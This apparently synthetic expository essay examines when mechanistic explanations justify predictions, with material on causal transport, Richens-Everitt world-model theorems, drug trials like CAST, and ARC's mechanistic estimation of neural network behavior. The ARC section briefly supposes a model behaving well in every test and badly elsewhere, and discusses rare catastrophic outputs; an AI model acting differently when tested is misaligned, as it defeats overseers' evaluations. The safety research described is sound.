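This reply works best when people can study the parts separately. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes a definition from Stuart Glennan that requires that a part could, in principle, be taken out of the mechanism and examined in another context. The encyclopedia notes that this may be too strict for short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. This requirement is also hard to meet in a neural network. Physicists have observed gravity in stones, tides and planets, but an attention head is trained along with the rest of its network, and researchers can usually observe it only there. They can give the network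 unusual inputs, but this will produce much less evidence than physicists have for gravity.

None of this refutes Hume, and Craver and Kaiser admit that knowledge of mechanisms solves neither Hume's problem nor Goodman's. Norton makes the stronger claim that the regress does no harm. In Norton's account, scientists adopt hypotheses provisionally and later support them with facts from across the science. Norton considers this circular support benign. The reply about parts requires only that many varied tests of the parts support a prediction better than repeated tests of the whole under one set of conditions, so it doesn't depend on Norton's claim.

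### Van Fraassen's objection

Bas van Fraassen, the best-known critic of inference to the best explanation, argues in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that people can choose only among the explanations they have thought of, and that the best of these may be the best of a bad lot. Unless they already have reason to think that one of these explanations is true, the best one may not even be probable. Making an explanation more informative doesn't make it more probable either. The claim that greenhouse gases are warming the planet can't be more probable than the claim that something about the planet is changing, because the first implies the second.

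The adding programs show how this can mislead a forecaster. A tester who can't read the code may consider carrying digits a much lovelier explanation of the test record than a 10,000-entry table, and so predict that the program will return 725 for 457 + 268. If the program uses the table, that prediction will be wrong.

I think the objection succeeds against the argument that an explanation will predict new cases because it accounts neatly for old ones. It is weaker when there is separate evidence for the explanation, such as the program's code, an intervention on the carry, or tests of the parts elsewhere. Douglas accepts the main point, and treats explanatory power as a sign that a theory is worth testing but not as a reason to believe it. Van Fraassen does not object to using theories for prediction. Someone who believes only that Newton's theory is right about observable things, and suspends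 judgment on whether gravitational forces exist, can still expect a period of 4.9 seconds on the Moon.

### When the prediction is justified

Despite these objections, an explanation supports a prediction about an unobserved kind of case if the explanation is true, the parts it describes still work in the new case, and nothing it leaves out changes the outcome there.

A false explanation can be detailed and fit everything seen so far. Someone who believed that air pushes a pendulum back to the middle would wrongly expect it not to swing on the Moon, where there is almost no air. The explanation need not be perfect, since Newton's theory is an approximation, but its errors have to be small in the new case. The parts can also fail in new conditions, as when a pendulum hangs from a rubber cord that could become brittle and snap in the cold of a lunar night.

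Omissions are harder to guard against. The formula assumes a small swing, so a pendulum that starts at 60 degrees takes about 7% longer than predicted. It also assumes that the support isn't falling. At the height of the International Space Station, gravity is still about 8.7 m/s², for which the formula gives a period of 2.1 seconds. But the station and everything in it are falling around the Earth together, so a pendulum on board doesn't swing back. Hempel noted that even astronomers who predict the position of Mars have to assume that no unexpected comet will hit it first.

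Nobody can be certain that all these conditions hold in an unobserved case. But the explanation suggests what to check before relying on it: the local gravity, the string, the size of the swing and the motion of the support. An observer with only the log of a million swings could check these too, but would have no particular reason to choose them over the color of the weight or the day of the week.

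## Causal knowledge under changed conditions: theorems and statistical tests

The pendulum formula includes gravity as a variable, so anyone who knows the Moon's gravity can predict a pendulum's period there. Nobody has a formula like that for how patients respond to a drug. Researchers often have trial results from one population and need to predict the results in another. Some causal knowledge can make that prediction possible, even without an equation for the whole process.

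### Carrying an effect from one city to another

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomized trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in every age group. The researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average and nobody has run a trial. Let x be the treatment, y the outcome and z the age group. P(y|do(x)) is the probability of the outcome if someone intervenes to give everybody the treatment, which may differ from the probability among people who chose to take it. An asterisk marks probabilities in New York. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, then

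P*(y|do(x)) = Σ P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The formula multiplies the Los Angeles result for each age group by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the products.

Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 0.10 in the young and by 0.30 in the old. If 80% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average effect there is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.14. If 30% of New Yorkers are young, the average effect in New York is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.24. Using the Los Angeles average to predict the effect in New York would underestimate it by about 40%.

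Demographers have used this kind of reweighting for more than a century. The hard part is justifying the assumption that the effect in each age group carries over from one city to the other. It does if the cities differ in their mix of ages but not in anything else that changes how people respond, such as other illnesses or the way doctors give the treatment.

The formula can fail if z stands for something other than age. Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead, which doesn't influence the treatment or the outcome but tends to rise with age. In Los Angeles, 10% of the young and 90% of the old score high on a language test, so 26% of the whole population does. In New York the figure is 66%. New York may have the same mix of ages as Los Angeles but with 60% of its young people scoring high, in which case the treatment's average effect there is 0.14, as in Los Angeles. Or skill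 may depend on age in the same way in both cities and New York may be 70% old, in which case the effect is 0.24. Putting language skill into the formula gives 0.19, which is wrong in both cases. The researchers can't tell from the test scores which case is real, because 66% of New Yorkers score high in both.

Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that researchers need to know the mechanisms that make the populations differ. They record this knowledge in a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences, and add a marker wherever a mechanism might differ between the two populations. Algebraic rules then determine whether and how the effect in the new population can be calculated. For example, z might be a cholesterol level that the treatment itself changes. If the populations differ only in how strongly cholesterol responds to the treatment, the right weights are the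 shares of treated people in the new population at each level, P*(z|x).

If every variable has a marker, nothing from the trial carries over. The prediction therefore depends on leaving some variables unmarked, which is a claim about the subject matter that is assumed when applying the rules.

### What a robust agent must have learned

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have causal knowledge to perform well across a wide enough range of changed conditions. An "agent" here is anything that makes decisions to achieve a high score, including a program that classifies images. The changes are interventions on the agent's environment, such as fixing a variable at some value or shifting it by a constant. The agent has information about what has changed but must decide without new training. If it makes the best decision under every such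 intervention, and under every random mixture of them, then its decisions are enough to reconstruct the causal diagram and the probabilities for all the variables that influence its score.

The proof uses the points at which the best decision changes. Suppose a doctor labels patients "ill" or "well" without examining them, and wants to get as many right as possible. The best label is "ill" whenever more than half the patients are ill. An intervention then makes each patient ill with probability q and otherwise changes nothing. If the doctor switches from "well" to "ill" when q passes 0.375, the natural illness rate p must satisfy 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so p is 0.2. If all the patients are then exposed to smoke and the doctor switches at q = 1/6, the same calculation gives an illness rate of 0.4. We can therefore infer from the doctor's labels that smoke causes illness, raising the rate from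 0.2 to 0.4.

Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also cover agents whose average score is within δ of the best possible. The reconstruction is then approximate and may miss weak causal links, but for small δ its errors shrink in proportion to δ. They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to make good decisions under such changes.

The theorem applies only if the agent's decision doesn't influence its score by changing the environment, so it covers diagnosis but not steering a robot. The best decision must also depend on the circumstances, since otherwise the agent could ignore them. The theorem excludes a few finely balanced environments where a variable affects the outcome without affecting the average score. The most demanding condition is that the agent must cope with interventions on all relevant variables, including those it can't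 observe.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a related result for agents that do act on their environment. Here the environment stays the same but the goals vary. Each goal may require up to n steps in order, or offer a choice between two such sequences. An agent that chooses well between two sequences reveals which is more likely to succeed. Suppose its chance of achieving any goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Then its choices determine an estimate of the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

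√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of up to 50 steps and 0.01 for goals of up to 5,000. The bound is uninformative for agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that such agents can be optimal without a model of their environment. In an experiment with 20 states and five possible actions, they recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

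The predictive model given by the 2025 theorem may not settle every causal question. When two quantities change together at each step, an agent can achieve its goals without knowing which one influences the other, but it would need to know this to cope with an intervention on one of them. Richens and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

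### Why an observer may need less

Both theorems concern what an agent must have learned about its environment. They don't imply that predicting the agent requires knowing how it works. The proofs reconstruct the agent's knowledge from its decisions alone. A colleague who has seen the doctor label patients correctly on many different wards can reasonably expect correct labels on the next similar ward. To predict which label the doctor will choose, the colleague also needs to know how common the illness is there, but may be able to look that up.

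Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to observers as well as agents, because making a prediction is one of the decisions it covers. Anyone who could predict a system accurately under every intervention on the variables that influence it would therefore have learned the causal relations among those variables. Few forecasters need to predict that much. Someone who expects only one or two kinds of change may need to know only a few of these relations, or none if the past pattern holds despite the change.

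### A test on sixteen prediction tasks

An easier way to use causal knowledge is to identify the variables that cause an outcome and estimate the rest from data with a statistical model. In *invariant prediction*, researchers assume that the relationship between an outcome and its direct causes stays the same when other conditions change, which is a statistical form of Woodward's invariance. A model that uses only those causes might then stay accurate where other correlations no longer hold.

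Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested this on 16 tasks, such as predicting a person's income, diabetes diagnosis or decision to vote. Each dataset contained several *domains*, such as regions or types of health insurance. They trained models on some domains and tested them on another. For example, they tested income predictions on New England using models trained on other parts of the United States.

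Nastl and Hardt sorted the variables, or *features*, using published research and, for the hospital tasks, a doctor's advice. In the diabetes task, 4 of the 25 features were clearly causes of diabetes: sex, education, marital status and former smoking. A broader set of 17 "arguably causal" features added others, such as obesity, that might be both a cause and a result of the disease. Six features, including high blood pressure, were probably effects of it. They then trained about 42,000 models, using many standard methods and some designed to find causal relationships.

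Models that used all the features were the most accurate on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, in both the familiar domains and the new one. Models that used the broader causal set also did better than those that used the narrow one on every task. On seven tasks, models that used only clear causes often did little more than predict the most common answer for everyone. They also didn't lose less accuracy than the other models when they moved to a new domain. In all five tasks where the researchers could identify effects of the outcome, adding these effects to the causes improved predictions in the new domain. The special causal methods needed at least two training domains. Eight tasks had enough, and the methods didn't beat ordinary models trained on the broader causal set on any of them.

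Nastl and Hardt may have put some features in the wrong group, so they trained another 468,000 models, mostly to check whether this mattered. They moved single features in and out of the causal sets and tried 500 random sets of features for each task. The only notable exception was predicting whether students would answer a question correctly. There, removing the feature for the skill being tested improved accuracy at new schools, although that skill obviously affects students' answers.

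### How the theory and the test can both be right

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that the test did not meet the conditions of the theory. They examined three tasks on which causal models had done especially badly. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal, including race and place of birth in the income task, were those whose relationship with the outcome changed most between domains. Many non-causal features kept almost the same relationship. The theory guarantees stability only for a model that includes all the direct causes, and sex, education, marital status and former smoking are surely not all the causes of diabetes. When other causes are missing from the data and differ between domains, the relationship between the measured causes and the outcome can change too.

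Even with the right causes, the size of the change matters. Machlanski and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data. A simplified version is

y = x + sr + noise

where x is a cause, r is a feature that is only correlated with the outcome, and s is the strength of that correlation. Let x, r and the noise be independent, with an average of zero and a variance of 1. In the training data s is always 1. With enough data, a model that uses both features predicts x + r, while a model that uses only the cause predicts x. If s then changes, their average squared errors are 1 + (1 − s)² and 1 + s².

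| Value of s in the new domain | Error using both features | Error using only the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (complete reversal) | 5 | 2 |

The causal model does better only if the correlation loses more than half its strength. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) derives a similar condition for real tests: datasets can show an advantage for causal methods only if the non-causal correlations reverse or become weak enough in the new domain. In the three tasks that Machlanski and colleagues examined, those correlations had hardly changed.

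Which model is better also depends on whether success is measured by average or worst-case error. If s can be anywhere from −1 to 1, ignoring r guarantees an error of no more than 2, and no other weight on r gives a better guarantee. But if s stays at 1 in nine new domains out of ten and falls to −1 in the tenth, the model that uses both features has an average error of 1.4, compared with 2 for the causal model. Nastl and Hardt measured accuracy in one new domain per task, while the theory's guarantee is for the worst possible domain. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes a causally motivated method that was about as accurate on average as the methods it was compared with, but more accurate than all of them when each was judged on its worst domain.

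These replies explain the benchmark's results but don't change its practical lesson. Nastl and Hardt claimed that data of this kind rarely meet the theory's assumptions, not that the theory is wrong, and incomplete lists of causes are normal in such data. For a moderate change of region or insurance type, the evidence favors using every available feature. The case for causal models is stronger when someone has a reason to expect a correlation to break down. In the example above, the training data alone can't provide that reason because s was always 1, so a forecaster has to know why r and y were correlated.

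The test was also limited because the researchers used causal knowledge only to select the causes. The models still had to learn from data how those causes combine. A full account of the mechanism would have included this, and might also have shown which relationships would change in New England.

### When a truer model forecasts worse

A model that leaves out a real cause can predict better even if nothing changes. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, explains this by dividing the expected squared error of a prediction into three parts:

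expected error = variance of the outcome + bias² + variance of the estimate

A model's prediction error has three sources. The first is random variation in the outcome, which no model can remove. The second is bias, which comes from using the wrong form of model, and the third is the error from estimating the model's parameters from a limited sample. Adding a true cause reduces bias but gives the modeler another parameter to estimate.

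Suppose an outcome depends on two independent causes, each with a variance of 1, and on noise with a variance of 100. The second cause has a coefficient of 1. Leaving it out adds 1 to the average squared error. Including it adds about 100/n, where n is the number of observations, because the modeler has to estimate its coefficient. That is about 2 with 50 observations, so the false model with one cause predicts better, and about 0.5 with 200, so the true model does. If the two causes instead have a correlation of 0.9, the first accounts for most of the variation in the second. Leaving the second out then adds only 0.19 to the error, and the true model predicts better only with more than about 526 observations.

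According to Shmueli, a simpler, false model is likely to predict better than the true one when data are noisy, effects are small, causes are closely correlated and samples are small. Many medical and social datasets meet several of these conditions. It is therefore a mistake to infer that one model is truer than another because it predicts better, or that it will predict better because it is truer.

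The disadvantage comes from having to estimate the model's parameters from the same limited data. It shrinks as the sample grows, and it doesn't arise when the parameters are known from other sources or when the model has none. For example, we already know the Moon's gravity, so we don't have to estimate it from a few noisy pendulum swings, and the rule for carrying a 1 in addition has no parameters to estimate.

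## Predicting from mechanisms in medicine and policy: the case record

Researchers can use Pearl and Bareinboim's formula to apply a trial result to a new population only if they already know where the two populations' mechanisms differ. In medicine, they often have to work this out for people they can't run the experiment on. For instance, toxicologists use rodents to test whether a suspected poison causes cancer, because feeding it to people would be unethical.

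### The extrapolator's circle

Daniel Steel, the critic of Norton mentioned earlier, examined such inferences in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). The easiest policy is to assume that whatever holds in rats also holds in people unless there is a known reason to doubt it. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out the odd consequence that extrapolation becomes easiest to justify when people know least, because someone who knows nothing about two species knows of no differences between them.

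A stricter policy would require that the substance act by the same mechanism in rats and people. But to check this, researchers seem to need to know already how it acts in people, and if they knew that, they wouldn't need the rat studies. Steel calls this difficulty the *extrapolator's circle*.

Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*. Researchers first work out each step of the mechanism in the animal. They then compare it with the human mechanism only at the stages where an important difference is likely. Sometimes one comparison can cover several stages. If stages A and B influence the outcome only through a later stage C, any important difference in A or B should show up at C. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021) note in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* that this shortcut works only if no other route to the outcome bypasses C and the earlier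 stages affect C in a distinctive way.

### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Steel's main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison made by molds that grow on crops such as corn and peanuts. It is a potent cause of liver cancer in rats, but Eaton, Williams and Coulombe (2025) report in *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1* that mice showed no tumors even at 150,000 parts per billion. The rat and mouse results therefore support opposite predictions about whether it causes liver cancer in people.

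Aflatoxin becomes toxic only when liver enzymes turn it into a reactive compound, an epoxide. The epoxide binds to DNA, forming an *adduct*, and cells with these adducts mutate unusually often. Other enzymes can neutralize the epoxide before it binds to DNA by joining it to a molecule called glutathione.

Mice resist aflatoxin because they detoxify the epoxide efficiently. Their liver extracts produce it nearly twice as fast as rat extracts and about five times as fast as human ones, so comparing production alone would wrongly suggest that mice are in the most danger. *NRF2 and the Ambiguous Consequences of Its Activation during Initiation* reports that aflatoxin became toxic to mouse livers when researchers removed the gene for the enzyme they thought protected the animals. This result supports the explanation that detoxification protects mice. Rats and people are much worse at detoxifying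 the epoxide, and human cells in culture showed the same kind of mutation as rats. Steel concluded that the rat was the better guide to people.

The outcome in people matches the prediction. Aflatoxin causes as many as 155,000 human liver cancers a year, according to an estimate in *Alpha-Class Glutathione S-Transferases in Wild Turkeys*. But scientists already knew before making the prediction that people exposed to aflatoxin had more liver cancer. Work on the mechanism helped show that aflatoxin was the cause.

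Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, deny that the aflatoxin research escaped the circle. They argue that researchers had to study human material to show that the stages were alike, and that this made the rat study redundant. Their conclusion is too strong, because tests on human cells can show that aflatoxin damages human DNA but not that the damage leads to tumors. The rat study supplied the evidence for that link. Anyone who combines the two findings still has to assume that the later stages, such as DNA repair, are similar enough in rats and people.

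The comparison was less reliable for estimating the size of the effect. Steel noted that human cells had more adducts than rat cells, which would make the effect in rats a lower limit for people. Trott cautions that Steel's comparison was between human cells in culture and cells in living rats. Gerdemann, Cramer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, later gave the same doses to cultured liver cells from all three. The rat cells formed the most adducts, according to the review *Aflatoxin B1*. At the lower dose, human cells processed about 20% of the poison in four hours, compared with 78% for rat cells and 99% for mouse cells.

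### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart specialists in the 1980s relied on a mechanism that seemed simpler than aflatoxin's. Many people who survive a heart attack have extra heartbeats that start too early in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. People with many of these beats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress the beats, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths. The *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias* recounts that doctors prescribed such drugs widely without checking whether they did. By April 1989 more than 200,000 Americans were taking the two drugs, according to manufacturers' estimates in Maloney's 1989 editorial, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

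The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored a trial to test the expectation. Enrollment began in 1987, after a pilot study with about 500 patients. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an official description, lists the main entry conditions: at least six extra beats an hour, few or no symptoms from them, and a limited pumping capacity. All patients first tried the drugs openly, with both they and their doctors knowing what they were taking. The investigators kept only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80%, then randomly assigned them to continue a drug or take a placebo, without patients or doctors knowing which. By March 1989, 1,727 of the 2,309 recruits had entered this stage. The drugs had suppressed the extra beats in all of them, so an initial failure to suppress them couldn't explain a bad result.

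In April the trial's safety board found to its surprise that 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. The *Preliminary report* (1989) puts the risk of death on the drugs at 2.5 times that on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5). The investigators stopped giving both drugs. The table shows the final count after an average of ten months, from the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989*.

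| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

The death rate was 8.3% on the drugs and 3.5% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. The investigators continued with a third drug, moricizine, but stopped that part early too because more patients died on it in the first two weeks. The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II* (2010) reports that in the longer phase, 49 patients on moricizine and 42 on placebo died or had a cardiac arrest because of an irregular heartbeat, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

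The investigators wrote in their final report that they didn't know why the drugs had killed people. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages for Safety Pharmacology?*, discuss one possible reason. An electrical impulse can travel around a loop of heart muscle and excite it again and again, but only if the muscle ahead has recovered from the last pass. The stretch of muscle that is still recovering has a length of

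wavelength = speed of the impulse × recovery time

and the impulse can keep circling only if this is shorter than the loop. Suppose the impulse travels at 0.5 meters per second and the muscle recovers in 0.25 seconds. The wavelength is then 12.5 centimeters, so a 10-centimeter loop is safe. If a drug slows the impulse to 0.3 meters per second, the wavelength falls to 7.5 centimeters and the impulse can circle. Encainide and flecainide do slow the impulse, so they may have prevented extra beats while making it easier for a fatal rhythm to continue.

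By the same formula, a drug that lengthens the recovery time should protect patients. The SWORD trial tested one such drug, d-sotalol, on similar patients. Researchers stopped that trial early too, after 5.0% of patients on the drug and 3.1% on placebo had died. Slow recovery can provoke a different dangerous rhythm, which may explain the extra deaths, though Lane and Tinker note that there is little evidence for this.

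The original reasoning had good support for two of its claims, that extra beats accompany sudden death and that the drugs suppress extra beats. Nobody had shown that suppressing the beats prevents death. The extra beats may be a sign of a damaged heart, with little influence on what happens next. Maloney mentions that beta blockers, another class of drug, improved survival after heart attacks, apparently for reasons unrelated to extra beats. The trial is therefore strong evidence that experts can mistake a correlation for a step in a mechanism, but weak evidence against predicting from a complete mechanism.

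### Four problems with relying on mechanisms

Howick and colleagues see the trial as an example of the most basic of four problems with extrapolating from mechanisms, which is that people's knowledge of them is often wrong or incomplete. Thalidomide relieved morning sickness but caused severe birth defects. Unexpected effects can also be beneficial. Researchers developed sildenafil for chest pain, but it was later sold as Viagra for erectile dysfunction.

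Another problem is that scientists usually study mechanisms in tightly controlled laboratory conditions, and there is no obvious reason why their findings should carry over to ordinary patients more easily than trial results do. In the laboratory, the herbal remedy St. John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many steroids and about half of all known drugs. This suggests that it would lower certain steroid hormones in people, but a clinical study found no such drop, presumably because the body compensated.

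Mechanisms can also behave paradoxically. Drugs for epilepsy sometimes cause seizures, and antidepressants sometimes deepen depression. The known part of the mechanism fails to predict these effects, so a forecaster doesn't have to settle whether a still unknown part would explain them. Howick and colleagues argue that assuming it would means assuming the body is deterministic, which needs its own argument.

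Their fourth problem is the extrapolator's circle, which they find in policy as well as in toxicology. A nutrition program in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu offered mothers advice and extra food for young children, among other services. Severe malnutrition fell by at least a third among children aged 6 to 24 months. A similar program in Bangladesh had little or no effect. Families there often gave the food to other members or used it to replace the child's usual meals. Men did the shopping, and in many households the mother-in-law ran the kitchen, so teaching mothers changed little.

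The philosopher Nancy Cartwright uses this case to argue that planners need to know the mechanism in the new place. Howick and colleagues object that the explanation came after the failure, and that a remedy based on it, such as keeping the food away from fathers and mothers-in-law, might have led to resentment and abuse. The resentment and abuse are hypothetical, but they are right that nobody used the mechanism to make a forecast.

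Knowing the mechanism sometimes helps predict whom a treatment will help or harm. Aspirin benefits people whose stroke came from a blocked artery and may harm those whose stroke came from a burst one, and a brain scan shows which kind a patient has had. The arthritis drug benoxaprofen did well in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed some elderly patients. The liver breaks down benoxaprofen and works less well in frail old people, so doctors could have foreseen the danger from the mechanism, but not from the trial results alone.

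### Refusing an extrapolation and making one

Most of the successes that Howick and colleagues accept are warnings. Pérez-González and Iranzo generalize this by distinguishing two roles for evidence of mechanisms. It has a *negative role* when it reveals a relevant difference between two populations, which shows that an extrapolation is unjustified, and a *positive role* when it reveals a close similarity that justifies one. They consider the negative role reliable and the positive role doubtful.

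Their main reason is that one relevant difference is enough to reject an extrapolation, while accepting it requires a match at all or most of the stages that matter. If a mechanism has ten such stages and researchers are 95% sure of a match at each, independently of the others, they can be only about 60% sure that all ten match. Even a perfect match may not be enough, because something else in the new population can offset the effect. Exercise makes soldiers on fixed rations lose weight, but people who choose their own meals may eat more and lose nothing. A trial in the new population would reveal this, but researchers who could run one wouldn't need to extrapolate.

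Pérez-González and Iranzo also compare real cases. As examples of the negative role, they cite the Bangladesh program and the Medical Research Council's decision in the 1940s not to recommend streptomycin. As examples of the positive role, they cite aflatoxin and cholesterol, which damages the arteries of both rabbits and people. They know of few positive examples in the social sciences.

The asymmetry is real, but on their definition, an unjustified extrapolation may still have a true conclusion. A researcher who refuses to extrapolate therefore makes no prediction about the new population and can hardly be wrong about it, which explains part of the asymmetry.

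It is also hard to tell which differences are relevant. Rat and human liver cells process aflatoxin at very different speeds. If researchers had rejected the inference from rats for that reason, they would have rejected a true conclusion. Pérez-González and Iranzo argue that an unnoticed mechanism could undermine such a refusal only by exactly canceling the known difference, which is unlikely. But "aflatoxin causes liver cancer" can be true of both species even if the effect is stronger in one. Researchers who understand a difference well can sometimes correct for it, as Pearl and Bareinboim's formula does for age.

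Withholding a drug can also harm patients. After the heart trial, guidelines warned doctors against giving flecainide to patients with many other kinds of heart disease. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* both argue that no relevant data supported extending the warning to these patients. Caution was reasonable after so many deaths, but the trial couldn't show that the drug would harm patients with these other conditions. If flecainide is safe for some of them, they have lost a useful treatment.

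### Why the cases give no success rate

These cases show that each kind of failure can happen, but not how often. Philosophers and doctors write about the heart trial because its result was a shock. Nobody writes a paper when a drug that works at 60 also works at 61, although doctors routinely expect this because the body changes little in a year. Counting published cases therefore can't show whether predictions from mechanisms usually succeed. It is also a weak basis for comparing the negative role with the positive one, because failed programs attract investigations, while a refused treatment often leaves no outcome to check.

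Hindsight adds to the difficulty. Once investigators know that benoxaprofen killed elderly patients, changes in the aging liver stand out among the many differences between old and young people. Beforehand, they might have worried just as much about differences that turned out to be harmless.

To estimate how often predictions from mechanisms succeed, researchers would have to write down every prediction before the trials began, including the dull ones, and then count how many came true. For comparison, they would also need forecasts for the same trials from people who had seen earlier results but knew nothing about the mechanisms.

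## Calculating a network's behavior from its weights instead of sampling it

Researchers can make this kind of comparison with neural networks. They can estimate the answer to a question about a network both by testing the network and by analyzing its weights, then run it billions of times to see which estimate was closer. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has organized its research around this comparison.

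### Two estimates from the same hundred runs

Suppose a network takes a string of n bits and outputs a number, and we want its average output over all 2ⁿ strings. To get a *sampling estimate*, we run the network on random strings and average the results. We can instead derive a *mechanistic estimate* from the network's structure, without assuming that untried inputs resemble tried ones.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network that outputs 1 on each of 100 sampled n-bit strings. Sampling estimates the network's average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator might start with only a rough argument that the average is 0. It can count the 100 known outputs, but they don't change its estimate for the other strings, so its answer is 100/2ⁿ, or about 0.0001 for 20-bit strings.

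If the network does output 1 every time, the mechanistic estimate is almost completely wrong. Sampling also gives good grounds for confidence, since the rule of three applies to random strings. The center replies that such a network must have some structure that causes this behavior, and that a mechanistic estimator could estimate 1 once it had an explanation of that structure.

Mike Winer of the Alignment Research Center explains this strictness in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). A model might behave well in every test and badly elsewhere, so the estimator never treats good test results as evidence about other inputs. Likewise, if two neurons' activations rise and fall together on 100 inputs, the estimator can't assume that they do so on others.

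Winer also gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. Estimating the average score from a sample of 1,000 random numbers would typically give an error of about 0.03. A mechanistic estimator can start by assuming that the scores behave like independent coin tosses, which gives an estimate of 0 without scoring any numbers. If they do behave that way, the true average is typically about 0.00003 away from 0, so this estimate is about a thousand times as accurate as the sampling one.

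In June 2026, Winer said the independence assumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis was proved with AI in November 2026.

### Events too rare to sample

The center wants to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. Suppose a detector labels an output catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, and each holds one time in a million. If we know from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, we can multiply their probabilities:

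10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Estimating each of the three probabilities takes roughly a million samples, or three million in all. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe by sampling alone would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

This shortcut works only if the conditions are independent, which the samples can't establish. Suppose that one phrase in a prompt makes all three conditions hold, and that this phrase accounts for one in a thousand of the times each condition holds. The catastrophe then happens about once in a billion uses, a billion times as often as estimated. Three million samples would almost certainly include no such case, so an analyst who missed the phrase's effect would probably not discover the mistake by testing.

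### The matching sampling principle

The center's main conjecture, the *matching sampling principle*, is that for any type of network, there is a mechanistic estimator at least as accurate on average as sampling in about the same computing time. The estimator must be given a suitable explanation of the particular network, and this explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's weights.

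To state this in symbols, start with sampling. The average of N random runs has an expected squared error equal to the variance of the network's output divided by N. Let N = 1/ε², so that ε = 0.01 means 10,000 runs. The principle then requires an estimator G that takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network and satisfies

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

M_θ is the network with weights θ, and π is the explanation. E and Var are the average and the variance over the variable in the subscript. The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the error from sampling. The input has two parts, c and x, and the estimator has to find the average over x for a randomly chosen c. The center added c because, if there were only one average to estimate, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

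The Alignment Research Center supports the principle with the example of a circuit that takes 100 bits. A simple argument predicts that it outputs 1 half the time, but the true figure is 49%, a difference that sampling can detect with about 10,000 runs. The difference may arise because parts of the circuit reuse the same inputs, in which case an explanation can describe the resulting correlations. Or it may be that only the first 10 bits affect the output, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. An explanation then only has to identify those bits, because the estimator can check all the combinations itself. If it has time for only 512, it can count how many of those give 1 and assume that half the rest do. This is only slightly better than sampling, so the principle requires only that the estimator match sampling in general.

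The center has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical claim. Still, one of its bold implications is that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another just by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, as accurately as by having them play.

### Does every surprising pattern have an explanation?

The principle assumes that explanations exist. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* takes this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. Mathematicians believe, but haven't proved, that every digit is equally common in π. If 3 made up 11% of the digits, Gowers would expect that someone could explain why.

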